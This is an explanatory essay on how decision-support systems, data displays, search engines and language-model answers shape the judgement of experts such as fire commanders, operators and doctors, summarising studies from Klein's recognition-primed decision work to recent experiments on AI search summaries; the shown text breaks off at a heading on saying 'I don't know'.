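# How AI Systems Affect Human Judgement and Recognition in Operational Decisions

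## How experienced people make operational decisions, and where machines enter

An operational decision is one that a person makes and has to act on during live work, usually under time pressure and with incomplete information. Fire commanders, pilots, emergency physicians, baggage screeners and military officers all make such decisions. Many of them now use decision-support systems, which are software that can display data, retrieve records, mark images, raise alarms and recommend actions, but that leaves the final decision to the person. How much these systems help depends partly on what the person already does well without them.

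### Recognition on the fire ground

A fire crew answered a call to a four-storey apartment building. The commander saw no smoke at the front. He went round the side and found the laundry chute alight in the basement, with flames spreading across the ceiling. He sent crews with hoses to the first and second floors to hit the fire from above, but they reported that the fire had already climbed past them. Back at the front, he saw smoke coming from under the eaves and pictured how the fire must have run up the chute to the fourth floor and begun pushing smoke down the corridor. He called for a second unit, broke off the attack and ordered a room-by-room search. Everyone got out, but the fire gutted the building.

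In *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), the psychologist Gary Klein uses this incident to explain his recognition-primed decision model. In this model, an expert recognises a situation as typical, thinks first of a workable action and tests it by imagining how it would go. An expert who recognises the situation also knows which cues matter, what to expect, what goal to pursue and what action is typical. A cue is a feature that an experienced person uses to identify the kind of situation. The commander judged that the blaze was a vertical-shaft fire that had only just started, and the important cue was how far up the shaft it had gone. He expected that his crews could get above the flames in time, his goal was to put the fire out before it spread, and the typical action was to use hoses on the upper floors.

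When his expectation proved wrong, all four changed together. The goal became rescue. The front stairway, which had hardly mattered until then, was now the main way out. He now expected that the fire might spread before everyone was out, and he acted on that expectation. He did not compare two plans at either point.

Decision makers rely more on this imagining, which Klein calls mental simulation, when the typical action does not quite fit. Another commander had to secure a semi-conscious woman who was hanging from the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass. The standard tool, a Kingsley harness, snaps on from the front, and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger both her and his crew, so he rejected it. The next standard tool, a Howd strap, had the same problem. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders,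 which fastens from behind with a single buckle, and he sent for one. All of this took less than a minute. He was looking for the first option that would work, and he judged each one before he thought of the next. This way of choosing had a drawback. The belt was cut to fit over a firefighter's coat, and the woman slid through it into the arms of a ladder crew below. A rope round her wrists would have been simpler, but he thought of that only later.

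Experienced people can also sense danger when events don't match their expectations. In a third incident, an officer led his men into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back and turned a hose on it. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was growing very hot and oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the real fire was in the basement. The officer attributed his decision to a sixth sense, but his interviewers thought he had reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

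### How good the evidence is

The overpass and the quiet house both come from *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988). The researchers interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' service, about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer told his story from beginning to end. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and went back over every point at which he could have done something else, 156 in all. In 127 of these (81%), the commander recognised the situation and took the action that went with it, rather than weighing a pair of options as the researchers had expected. In 18 he compared options, and in 11 he put together a new one.

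By the commanders' own estimates, 78% of the decisions took less than a minute. The figure of "more than 80%" in later summaries is right only if one leaves out a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for most of a week. The local crews had never dealt with anything like that fire, and they made 10 of their 22 decisions by recognition, compared with 117 of 134 elsewhere.

All these findings rest on the commanders' own accounts of events, some of them more than five years old. The researchers coded answers such as "immediately" as under a minute. The alternatives often came from the researchers too. When an officer could think of no other option, they asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes they supplied the option themselves. They did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way, though Klein reports agreement of 87% to 94% for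 the coding methods in later work. The quiet house case shows a more serious problem with self-reports, since a commander can make a very good decision and be wrong about how he made it.

Klein concedes in the 1993 book that the commanders may have been comparing options without knowing it, but argues that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims they were. That is a fair reply, but the 81% still counts only what commanders noticed themselves doing. The share also varies a good deal between studies. When the same research group counted only the non-routine command decisions in a second fireground study, recognition accounted for 58% among experts and 46% among novices. Among tank platoon leaders in their first days of training, it accounted for 42%. Klein (1997), in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, cites a simulated task in which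 electronic warfare technicians made 93% of their decisions without comparing options.

Klein and colleagues studied how the commanders decided but not whether they decided well, a second gap that matters more for anyone designing a machine to help. Chess offers evidence on this question because the quality of moves can be graded. Klein describes an experiment in which 16 players, some mediocre and some very strong, thought aloud over four positions. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves worth playing, yet 41 of the 64 moves the players thought of first were among those 20. A separate study looked at speed chess, where players had about six seconds a move instead of two and a half minutes. Weaker players' blunder rate rose from 11% of moves to 25%, while the experts' rate stayed at 7% to 8%. So a first idea can be a good one, and skill helps players choose well under time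 pressure. But chess players can see the whole position and their mistakes have prompt consequences, while people in many workplaces have incomplete information and wait longer to see the results of their mistakes.

### When intuition deserves trust

Klein spent years debating this with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist famous for experiments showing how intuition goes wrong. In their 2009 joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict what happens, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through practice and feedback. How confident the person feels does not show whether their intuition is sound.

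House fires meet both conditions fairly well. A commander sees hundreds, and the smoke turns whitish within a minute or so if the water is reaching the seat of the fire. Neonatal intensive care meets them too. Some nurses could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Interviewers identified the cues by taking the nurses back through particular cases. Several of the cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

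As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew each man. Results from the training school showed that his forecasts were almost useless, but the feeling persisted. *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study* (Roth, Klein and Ernst, 2021), a review for the US Army, cites a divide between professions, with livestock judges and insurance analysts tending to judge well and clinical psychologists and personnel selectors less well. Anticipating an enemy is harder still, and Klein warned in 1993 that recognition there can lead to "tunnel vision and self-deception".

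A simple formula may do better than people who have learned the cues badly or apply them inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein recount a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgements alone. On new cases, the models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Their advantage was consistency, since people often judge the same profile differently when they see it twice.

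### Four places for a machine

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as knowing, at a given moment, what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Roth and colleagues describe a helicopter mission that shows all three parts. A crew was flying soldiers to a house to capture a man. Three minutes out, the mission commander saw a wall around the compound that the pre-flight imagery had not shown. He knew that the soldiers had no ladders, so the wall would delay them, and he foresaw that their target would use the delay. He therefore landed inside the wall. Endsley distinguishes situation awareness from the decision itself, because a person can understand a situation perfectly and still choose badly.

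Machines can enter at any point along this path. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divided it into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An airliner's collision-avoidance system can cover all four. It gathers information by querying nearby aircraft by radio, analyses the replies to work out how soon each aircraft will come closest, and chooses an action when it tells the pilot to climb or descend. The pilot usually flies the manoeuvre by hand, but on some airliners the autopilot can carry it out.

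Each stage can be automated to a different degree. A designer may, for example, automate the gathering of information completely and leave the choice to a person. Klein's model gives a reason to doubt that this division is safe. If recognising the kind of situation brings the typical action to mind, a machine that labels the situation partly determines the response, even when a person makes the formal decision. A wrong label can then lead to automation bias, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine did not report it.

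### Measuring detection

Much of the work in the first two stages is detection, such as deciding whether a bag contains a weapon or a scan shows a tumour. The terms used here come from signal detection theory and apply to both people and machines. A hit is a correct report of a target, and the hit rate is the share of targets that are reported. A false alarm is a report of a target that is not there, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a target that are wrongly reported as having one. The base rate is the share of all cases in which a target is present.

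Two screeners with different hit rates may be equally good at telling weapons from hairdryers, if one of them simply calls for a search more readily. The theory therefore separates two quantities. Discrimination is how well someone tells targets from non-targets, and the usual measure is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The criterion is how much evidence someone requires before saying that a target is present:

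c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas assume that the evidence from targets and the evidence from non-targets follow separate normal curves of equal width. A d′ of zero means performance is no better than guessing. The value of c is negative when someone is inclined to say yes and positive when they are reluctant to.

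A screener with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and a c of 0. Suppose that after a scare she becomes more cautious and catches 96% of weapons, but also stops 22% of harmless bags. Her d′ is now 2.52, almost unchanged, while her c has dropped to about −0.5. She is no better at telling bags with weapons from harmless ones, but she now calls for a search on weaker evidence.

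How often an alarm is correct depends on the base rate, which appears in neither formula. Suppose the screener works at her original rates and one bag in ten contains a weapon. Out of 10,000 bags, she raises 900 correct alarms and 900 false ones, so half her alarms are correct. If one bag in a hundred contains a weapon, she raises 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only about one in twelve is correct.

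### Six ways to get in an expert's way

Klein wrote his 1997 report for the US Air Force, when military planners hoped that superior information would bring faster and better decisions. He argued that the technology supplying that information could make skilled people worse at making decisions, and offered six hypotheses about how this might happen. His evidence for them is uneven, and all of it predates the systems now in use.

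1. Excessive data. Experts work from a small set of telling cues, and a flood of data can bury them. Klein cites a review of laboratory and field research in which people often picked out irrelevant data and decided worse for using it. He also cites expert meteorologists who agreed less about microbursts (sudden, violent downdraughts) as their information grew in amount and quality. That is weaker support, since forecasters can disagree more without being less accurate on the whole.

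2. Pre-processed data. Experts like to build their own picture from the raw material. Veteran controllers on radar aircraft told Klein's team that they had had a better feel for the situation in earlier jobs on the ground, when they marked targets on the screen with a grease pencil, than they had once computers tagged the aircraft for them. This is recollection, and nobody compared their performance under the two arrangements.

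3. Excessive procedures. Fixed routines take away an expert's freedom to adapt. Air Force weather forecasters had to use a system built around a set sequence of steps. Klein reports that it helped novices to produce mediocre forecasts and held back the real experts, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on who is on shift. In a separate experiment, experienced Navy officers did worse after training to scan and review every relevant item than when they looked only at what they needed.

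4. Forced formal analysis. Software often requires its user to break a problem into parts and enter a value for each. Several psychologists had found that people who first analyse the elements of a complex case in this way then make poorer overall judgements than people who simply judge it. Of the six hypotheses this one had perhaps the best experimental support.

5. Passive data handling. Skilled people go looking for information, and a system that delivers it in summaries and message queues may wear that habit away. Klein's illustration is the neurologist Oliver Sacks's patient who regained his sight after decades of blindness, and who could see shapes and colours but did not think to look at faces. It is a vivid analogy, but it is not evidence about commanders.

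6. Interfaces that hide the overall picture. A display can do this by crowding the screen, by letting a value change without drawing attention to it, or by demanding a string of small tasks before it will refresh. Klein did not think that replacing numbers with graphics was a general cure, because for some tasks, such as finding a pattern in data, people do better with the numbers.

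## Displays and data visualisation

A display shapes a decision before its user starts to think about it, because its designer has already chosen which variables to show, which to put side by side, which changes will catch the eye and what to leave out. Those choices determine which cues are available to an expert who works by recognition.

OneBusAway, an app that predicts bus arrivals in several American cities, tells riders how late each bus is running. When Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested a modified version for *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, some people misread this label as a guide to how uncertain the prediction was. The prediction already allowed for the delay, so the researchers removed the label. Their version also drew each forecast along a timeline. On a phone, a bus due late enough would have fallen off the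 right-hand edge, so they made the timeline slide as the user scrolled down to later buses.

### Readings and relations

Control rooms often use mimic displays, which are diagrams of a plant's pipes, pumps and valves with a reading beside each. But operators may care most about something that no single instrument measures, such as whether a tank is gaining or losing heat. Vicente and Rasmussen address this problem in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, noting that people in complex plants cannot directly see the properties that their goals depend on. Their solution, ecological interface design, shows operators the physical relations they have to control as well as the components.

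*Memory recall in a process control system* (Vicente, 1992) tested the idea on a simulated plant in which two pumps feed two reservoirs through six valves. The operator must keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C, with enough water in each to meet demand. One display showed the settings of the valves, pumps and heaters, and the volume, temperature and demand for each reservoir. The other added the flows of water and heat and a drawing of how they balance.

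The plain display shows everything the operator needs to detect a leak in the first reservoir, but the operator has to do the calculation. Suppose one pump delivers 9 units a second and the two valves after it stand at 6 and 3. The first reservoir then gets 9 × 6/(6 + 3) = 6 units a second from that pump. If the other pump adds 2 and demand takes 6, the volume should rise by 2 units a second. If it rises by only 1, water is escaping.

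In the relational display, a bar at the top of the reservoir shows the water coming in, a bar at the bottom shows the water going out, and a line joins their ends. The line slopes one way when the bottom bar is wider, which means the volume should be falling, and the other way when the top bar is wider, which means it should be rising. The operator can see how fast the volume should change and compare that with its actual change. A second graphic does the same for energy, and a third shows how volume and energy together set the temperature.

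Vicente showed both displays to 24 graduate students, half of them engineers and half from outside science and engineering. Each scenario lasted 25 to 30 seconds. Sometimes the plant ran normally, and sometimes it had a leak, a blocked valve or a change in the temperature of the incoming water. In half the scenarios he had shuffled the readings so that they broke the laws of physics. The students then said what they thought had happened. With the relational display, they were more accurate at spotting the impossible scenarios, separating faults from normal running and naming the exact event. They also better remembered the variables that mattered most to the diagnosis. In the main analysis the engineers did not diagnose reliably better than the others, which Vicente had not expected.

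The relational display, however, showed 34 variables, while the plain one showed 16. When a valve was blocked, its setting stayed the same but the flow through it dropped to zero, and only the relational display had a bar for that flow. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from the extra readings rather than from how it displayed them, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The students also only watched the plant and did not run it.

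A later study with professional operators, *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008), found a narrower benefit. Six licensed crews worked through scenarios in a full simulator of their own type of nuclear reactor. The study compared ecological displays with a computerised version of the plant's old wall panels and with an improved version that had some graphics and small trend charts. Plant procedures covered half the scenarios. The researchers scored the period before the first alarm separately from the response afterwards.

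The ecological displays had a marked advantage only while operators were watching for unanticipated events. Once an alarm had sounded, or when a procedure fitted the fault, the type of display made no difference to their performance. The researchers had expected the ecological displays to do better overall, and best of all when the procedures did not apply. The result makes sense, because an operator who already has an alarm and a procedure has less need to work out what the plant is doing. But the displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the result rests on six turbine operators. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, a 25-year retrospective, also reports usability problems in attempts to apply the approach to other kinds of work.

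### One bus and twenty dots

Many operational decisions are difficult because the outcome is uncertain. A forecast can give only the most likely outcome, or it can show the range of outcomes and how likely each one is. Fernandes and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people playing a city administrator preparing for bad weather made better decisions when the forecast included its uncertainty. Their own study used quantile dotplots, which divide a forecast into equally likely outcomes and draw each one as a dot. In a plot of 20 dots, each dot represents a 5% chance, so readers can count dots instead of estimating the area under a curve.

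This example uses the coin values from one of their scenarios. A rider is at home watching television before meeting friends for brunch. Each minute at home earns 8 coins, each minute at brunch earns 14, and each minute at the bus stop costs 14. For simplicity, the next bus comes exactly 30 minutes after the first. The app might show only that the bus will come in 12 minutes. A dotplot of the same forecast has one dot at minute 6, one at 9, two at 10, three at 11, five at 12, three at 13, two at 14, and one each at 15, 16 and 18.

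Getting to the stop a minute later is worth 22 coins, because the rider gains 8 at home and saves 14 by waiting less at the stop. Missing the bus costs 840 coins: 420 for the extra half-hour at the stop and 420 for the lost half-hour of brunch. Each dot that passes before the rider arrives therefore costs 840/20 = 42 coins on average. Arriving at minute 9 instead of minute 6 is worthwhile because it gains 66 coins and lets only one dot pass. Arriving another minute later is not worthwhile, because it gains only 22 coins and lets a second dot pass.

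| Minute at which the rider reaches the stop | Dots already gone | Chance of missing the bus | Average payoff in coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 1,221 |
| 9 | 1 | 5% | 1,245 |
| 10 | 2 | 10% | 1,225 |
| 11 | 4 | 20% | 1,163 |
| 12 | 7 | 35% | 1,059 |

The payoffs include 1,260 coins for a full 90 minutes at brunch. A rider who counts the dots aims for minute 9, while one who sees only "12 minutes" might aim for minute 12, or for minute 11 to be safe. The dots also let the rider adjust when the stakes change, which a single predicted time does not. If the next bus came 10 minutes after the first instead of 30, each dot would cost only 14 coins, and the best time would be minute 10.

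Fernandes and colleagues gave 408 people 40 such decisions each. Each person used one of ten displays, which included a single arrival time, sentences giving the chance that the bus would arrive at a certain time or later, intervals, smooth probability curves, and dotplots of 20 or 50 dots. After each choice, the program drew an arrival time at random from the forecast, showed the outcome and paid out coins, which were later exchanged for real money. The researchers scored each choice by its average payoff over all possible arrival times, as a share of the best possible average, so that luck did not affect the score.

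By the end, people using 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible payoff, about five percentage points more than people who saw a single time, and their choices were more consistent. One other display came close, a curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each possible time of reaching the stop. Researchers had worried that this kind of curve would confuse the public. It directly shows riders what they want to know, much as the relational display in Vicente's plant shows the operator how fast the volume should be changing. In interviews for earlier research, riders had found ordinary probability curves more attractive than dotplots, and some had asked for them. People using those curves did worse in this experiment, so what people like is a poor guide to which display to give them.

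The sentences gave mixed results. Those based on a 60% or a 99% chance worked nearly as well as 20 dots, while people given an 85% chance hardly improved with practice and ended up close to those who saw a single predicted time. The researchers suggest that a sentence gives only one point on the forecast, which may not be the one needed for the decision. They also suspect that people treat 85% and 99% as much the same.

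People can also misread a picture of uncertainty as showing some other feature of the world. Given a range for tomorrow's highest temperature, for example, some people read the bottom of the range as tomorrow's lowest temperature. Psychologists call this a deterministic construal error. The hurricane forecast cone, which spreads out from a storm's present position on the map, can lead to the same error. The cone marks where the centre of the storm will probably travel, and it widens because forecasts become less certain further ahead. Someone who makes this error thinks the storm will grow as it moves, or takes the edge of the cone for the edge of the danger. But strong winds and flooding can reach well beyond the cone, and the centre itself sometimes leaves it. Drawing the cone more clearly would not help that reader, because the error is about what the cone represents.

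### Measuring what a display is worth

A score of 97% sounds excellent, but it means little unless one knows how well people would have done without the display. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, supply that comparison. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each outcome occurs and makes perfect use of any information. They work out what this person would earn without seeing the display, by making the best fixed choice every time, and then what the same person would earn with it:

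value of information = best average payoff with the display − best average payoff without it.

The difference between an ideal decision-maker's scores with and without the display is the most that the information could add for anyone. If real users score no higher than the ideal decision-maker does without the display, their scores give no evidence that they got anything useful from it.

One example is the decision whether to salt a car park on a cold night. The forecast low is always 5°C, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far the real temperature tends to stray from the forecast, is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees. The chance of freezing is then 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, and about 8% overall. Leaving the car park unsalted on a freezing night loses 100 points and salting it needlessly loses 10, so salting is the better choice once the chance of freezing passes one in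 eleven. Without a forecast, the ideal decision-maker never salts and loses an average of 7.96 points a night. With a display that shows the spread, the same person salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses an average of 5.69 points, 2.27 fewer. A display that gives only the expected temperature doesn't reduce the loss, however good its design, because it shows 5°C every night.

The team, which included Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who had worked on the bus experiment, applied the method to that experiment. Someone who never looked at the app and always went to the stop at the same well-chosen time would have earned 92%, 90% or 96% of the best possible payoff, depending on the scenario. The worked example above shows why. A rider who aims for minute 12 misses the bus seven times in twenty but still earns 85% of the maximum, because most of the coins come from brunch. So the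 single-time group, at about 92%, did roughly as well as a good fixed choice, and the 50-dot group got a little over halfway from there to the maximum. This comparison is rough because the original analysis pooled the three scenarios. Perfect use of the app over all 40 decisions would also have added only 4 to 28 cents to a payment of $2 to $4, so some people may not have bothered to study it.

Wu and colleagues also got a different ranking when they counted every trial instead of only the last and analysed the scenarios separately. The 60% sentence came first in two scenarios, and the 85% sentence, which had the worst average in the original study, came first in the third. The 50-dot plot came fourth, fourth and eighth out of ten. Their analysis has a weakness too, because they could not reproduce the original payoffs exactly. They report only that theirs were within 100 coins of the originals,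 a margin larger than the most any display could add to a decision, which was 69 to 93 coins. Together, the two analyses give some support for showing uncertainty but don't settle which way of showing it is best.

The method can also show whether a user decided poorly because they could not tell one forecast from another or because they saw the difference and still chose wrongly. In the bus experiment, the second problem was a large source of loss. Most of the displays conveyed well over half of the useful information, but people still lost coins by choosing badly. Those who saw intervals had the most trouble turning that information into a good choice, while those who saw the curve of remaining chances had little.

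People can also make good decisions from a chart even when they estimate the odds poorly. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) asked people whether to pay for a new player in a fantasy sports team. Participants saw the team's predicted scores with and without the player, shown as intervals, smooth curves, dotplots or animations of possible results, and also estimated how likely the team was to score more with the player than without. When Wu and colleagues reanalysed the results, the decisions were close to ideal given the information people had taken from the charts, but the estimates were much worse. The question about odds was harder to answer from the charts and less relevant to the decision, so asking only for probabilities would have made the charts look ineffective.

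This matters for newer tools that explain charts as well as drawing them. *VizTA* (2025), for example, describes a conversational interface meant to help people understand charts of probability distributions. Such a tool may well help someone who cannot read the chart, but it will do less for someone who reads it correctly and then chooses badly, which was a large part of the problem in the bus experiment. A program that builds a dashboard on request also selects the variables, so testing it properly would mean comparing its users' decisions with the best decisions anyone could make from the same underlying data. Otherwise, a dashboard that omits the crucial variable could still score well for clarity.

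### More data and more graphics

People have to find the information they need and decide what to disregard, often in a hurry. Information overload is the point at which this work makes their decisions worse. An ideal decision-maker would never reach that point, because they could ignore useless information without effort. Clutter is a related problem on the screen itself, where some items make others harder to find.

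Klein describes forecasters who agreed less as their information grew. Klein also cites work by Lusk and Hammond, who measured accuracy and found that forecasts did not become more accurate as information increased. The accuracy finding is better evidence against the belief that more data helps, but it does not show that more data does harm.

Even useful information may not make work safer, because people can use the benefit for something else, such as speed. Klein says that when ships got radar, captains used it to go faster and the number of accidents stayed the same, though he gives no figures. He expected military commanders to use better information to decide sooner, with as much uncertainty as before. A shared map may also remove only some of a commander's uncertainty. Satellite positioning can show him where friendly troops are, but not what the enemy commander intends to do.

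In Vicente's experiment, students did better with 34 variables than with 16, probably because many of the additional ones were the flows and balances that they would otherwise have had to work out. This is a good reason not to treat the number of items on a screen as the problem. In early trials of the bus display, people did about equally well with or without a predicted time beside the picture of uncertainty. The number of dots mattered more. In earlier research, people's estimates were no better with too many dots on a small screen than with an ordinary probability curve, perhaps because they could no longer count the dots at a glance.

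How much detail a display needs also depends on who is using it. Klein's team found that the most skilled weather forecasters sometimes plotted data by hand because the computer's maps were too coarse to show subtle local features. They also preferred to start a shift by going back through the last several hours of data and working out for themselves what the weather was doing, rather than with a briefing or a computer-generated report.

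## Search tools and machine-written summaries

The forecasters who skipped the briefing and went back through the raw data chose for themselves what to look at. Nobody can do that for everything they need to know, so people also ask for information. Many now ask a search engine or a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a question. Such a request goes through several steps, and something can get lost at each.

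Suppose a doctor whose patient developed a rash after taking amoxicillin searches for "amoxicillin allergy". Her search terms already include a diagnosis. The search engine finds pages that match them and ranks the pages by how relevant they seem. People with glandular fever often get a rash when they take amoxicillin, even if they aren't allergic to it, but a page about that may rank too low for her to see. If a language model then summarises the top pages in a paragraph, it may drop the one sentence that mentioned glandular fever. A clear summary also gives her little reason to read further.

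### Why experts do their own looking

According to Klein, the relevance of a piece of data depends on what the expert thinks is going on. An assistant who prepares a summary without knowing the commander's current theory cannot tell which detail would confirm or overturn it. Experienced decision makers therefore often tell their staff to filter nothing, which leaves them with too much data. Klein argues that they need a way to find the few details that matter when they want them.

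Klein thinks less talented commanders search for more data to put off hard choices, and that they ask for data that will take too long to arrive and won't settle the matter. Listing information needs in advance doesn't seem to help much either. In many of the exercises his team observed, commanders announced their critical information requirements, and in almost every case everyone then ignored those requirements.

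The forecasters who plotted their own maps and the controllers on AWACS radar aircraft who missed using their grease pencils fit this account, but both examples are field reports. The forecasters who plotted by hand were also the most skilled, so their skill may have led to the habit rather than resulted from it. A controlled test would give equally skilled people the same information in raw or prepared form and compare their decisions. The experiments below test separate steps of a search, mostly with members of the public and sometimes with doctors. None of them makes this comparison with forecasters or controllers.

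### Questions that contain an answer

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with almost 10,000 people. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as caffeine and health or future crime rates, and then wrote the search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged which way each term leaned. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way or the other, depending on the topic. The lean tended to match what the person already believed, with modest correlations of 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, among people who picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had been trying to confirm a belief.

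To test whether the wording of a search affects what people believe, the researchers assigned search terms at random. Some people googled "Nuclear energy is good", for example, and others "Nuclear energy is bad". Because assignment was random, the two groups should have started with similar beliefs. After searching, their beliefs differed on all six topics, in the direction of their search terms. The gap ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. The search results seem to have caused the gap, because people who saw identical results for different caffeine search terms did not differ in their beliefs. In another study, students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Among those who had searched for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had searched for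 risks.

Answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had a similar effect, even though they acknowledged the opposing view. The gap was about half a standard deviation for gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy. Google's gap was much larger for nuclear energy, about the same for gas prices and smaller for crime, so a written answer was not consistently better or worse than a page of links.

Having people search a second time did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs. Asking them before they searched how the opposite search term might have changed their minds helped more, cutting the gap on caffeine from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale. Leung and Urminsky had more success with changes to the tool. In their last study, 793 people wrote their own questions about age and mental ability, and one of two chatbots answered. One chatbot was told to give the most relevant answer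 and the other to cover several perspectives, both within the same length limit. People who got the broad answers ended with more favourable beliefs about ageing (3.98 against 3.40) and found the answers just as useful and relevant as the other group did.

These studies show that broader results change beliefs, but not that they make beliefs more accurate, since it is hard to say what the correct rating for caffeine would be. Even when everyone had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks", people's prior beliefs predicted their later beliefs nearly as well as when they chose their own search terms (a coefficient of 0.55 against 0.64). Broader results might matter more to someone like the doctor with the rash, whose question has a right answer that she has not thought of, but the studies did not test that.

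### Written answers against lists of links

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) compared a search engine with a language model on questions that had right answers. The 90 participants imagined running a delivery service and made five choices, each between two SUVs. The better SUV had more cargo space, with the rear seats folded down, relative to its length. One group used a search engine that returned links, while the other used a GPT-3.5 tool that replied in sentences and could do the arithmetic.

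Language model users took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, while search engine users took 3.4. On the four routine comparisons, language model users were right 95% of the time and search engine users 92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Language model users also enjoyed the work more, rating it 4.4 out of 5 against 3.1. Halving the time without losing accuracy would help in any job that involves looking up routine facts.

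The researchers included the Toyota 4Runner in the fifth comparison because the model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up, which made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one. On this comparison, the language model's users were right 47% of the time and the search engine's users 93%. Of the 51 people with the language model, 30 asked a single question, and 23 of those accepted a wrong answer. Most of the 23 had pasted the task instructions into the tool, while the seven who got a correct answer had reworded them. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again. Afterwards, the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally.

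Even if the three-point advantage on routine comparisons is real, the language model's users would be less accurate overall if more than about one comparison in sixteen were like the fifth. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a newer one may well give the correct figure for the 4Runner, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a plausible wrong figure than of how often they will encounter one. A list of links at least lets people see whether several sites agree and who published each number.

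A second experiment, with 120 people and the still older GPT-3, tested a warning. A language model assigns a probability to each word or number it produces, and the tool marked a measurement in red when that probability was 50% or less. On the difficult comparison, 26% of people chose correctly without any marks, 53% with red marks, and 58% when the tool also marked confident numbers in green. The marks helped mainly by getting people to ask again. But the researchers had supplied the model with correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last task, so low confidence matched error more closely than it may in ordinary use. If a model gives a wrong number a high probability, the tool doesn't mark it red, and the two-colour version marks it green.

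### Whether people look further

Google now places machine-written summaries called AI Overviews, with links to their sources, on many of its results pages. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had just over 1,000 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid the summaries for some participants and left the page unchanged for others. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who did not. The summaries therefore cut clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% according to the researchers' later article for ProMarket. People did not make up for this by searching more often. Those who lost the summaries were as satisfied with their searches as those who kept them.

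Few people open the sources that a summary cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed browsing records and found that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. This does no harm if the summary is correct and complete, but if it contains a mistake, the citation can only protect readers if someone follows it. The study did not measure how well informed people were afterwards.

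AI summaries do not always narrow what people see. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment in which The Washington Post put an AI answer above the search results on its site for 10,922 readers, while 26,639 others saw only the results. Each answer cited up to five articles, and both groups searched the same archive. The answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and increased the information they had in common. A newspaper's own archive is a favourable setting for this test because its editors have reviewed everything in it.

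Some people have to check a machine's answers against its sources as part of their job. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of helping them. Participants judged facts that an AI had apparently extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had planted errors, so on average 30% of these facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the AI's answer, and the third had an explanation of the answer written by a language model.

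Both kinds of help saved time. People with the three paragraphs judged about as accurately as people with the full article, whereas people with the explanations accepted more of the wrong answers. The result for the paragraphs is encouraging because the program had looked for text that resembled the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong, much like a person with a narrow query. Perhaps real passages from the article still let people see the mismatch. The comparison put the explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why a false one was wrong instead. Irons and colleagues think the full article may still be the safer choice for more complicated answers.

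Someone who checks a chatbot's answer elsewhere on the web may get another machine-written answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants could check a chatbot's answer against any source they liked, including other chatbots and the summaries on search pages.

### Saying "I don't know"

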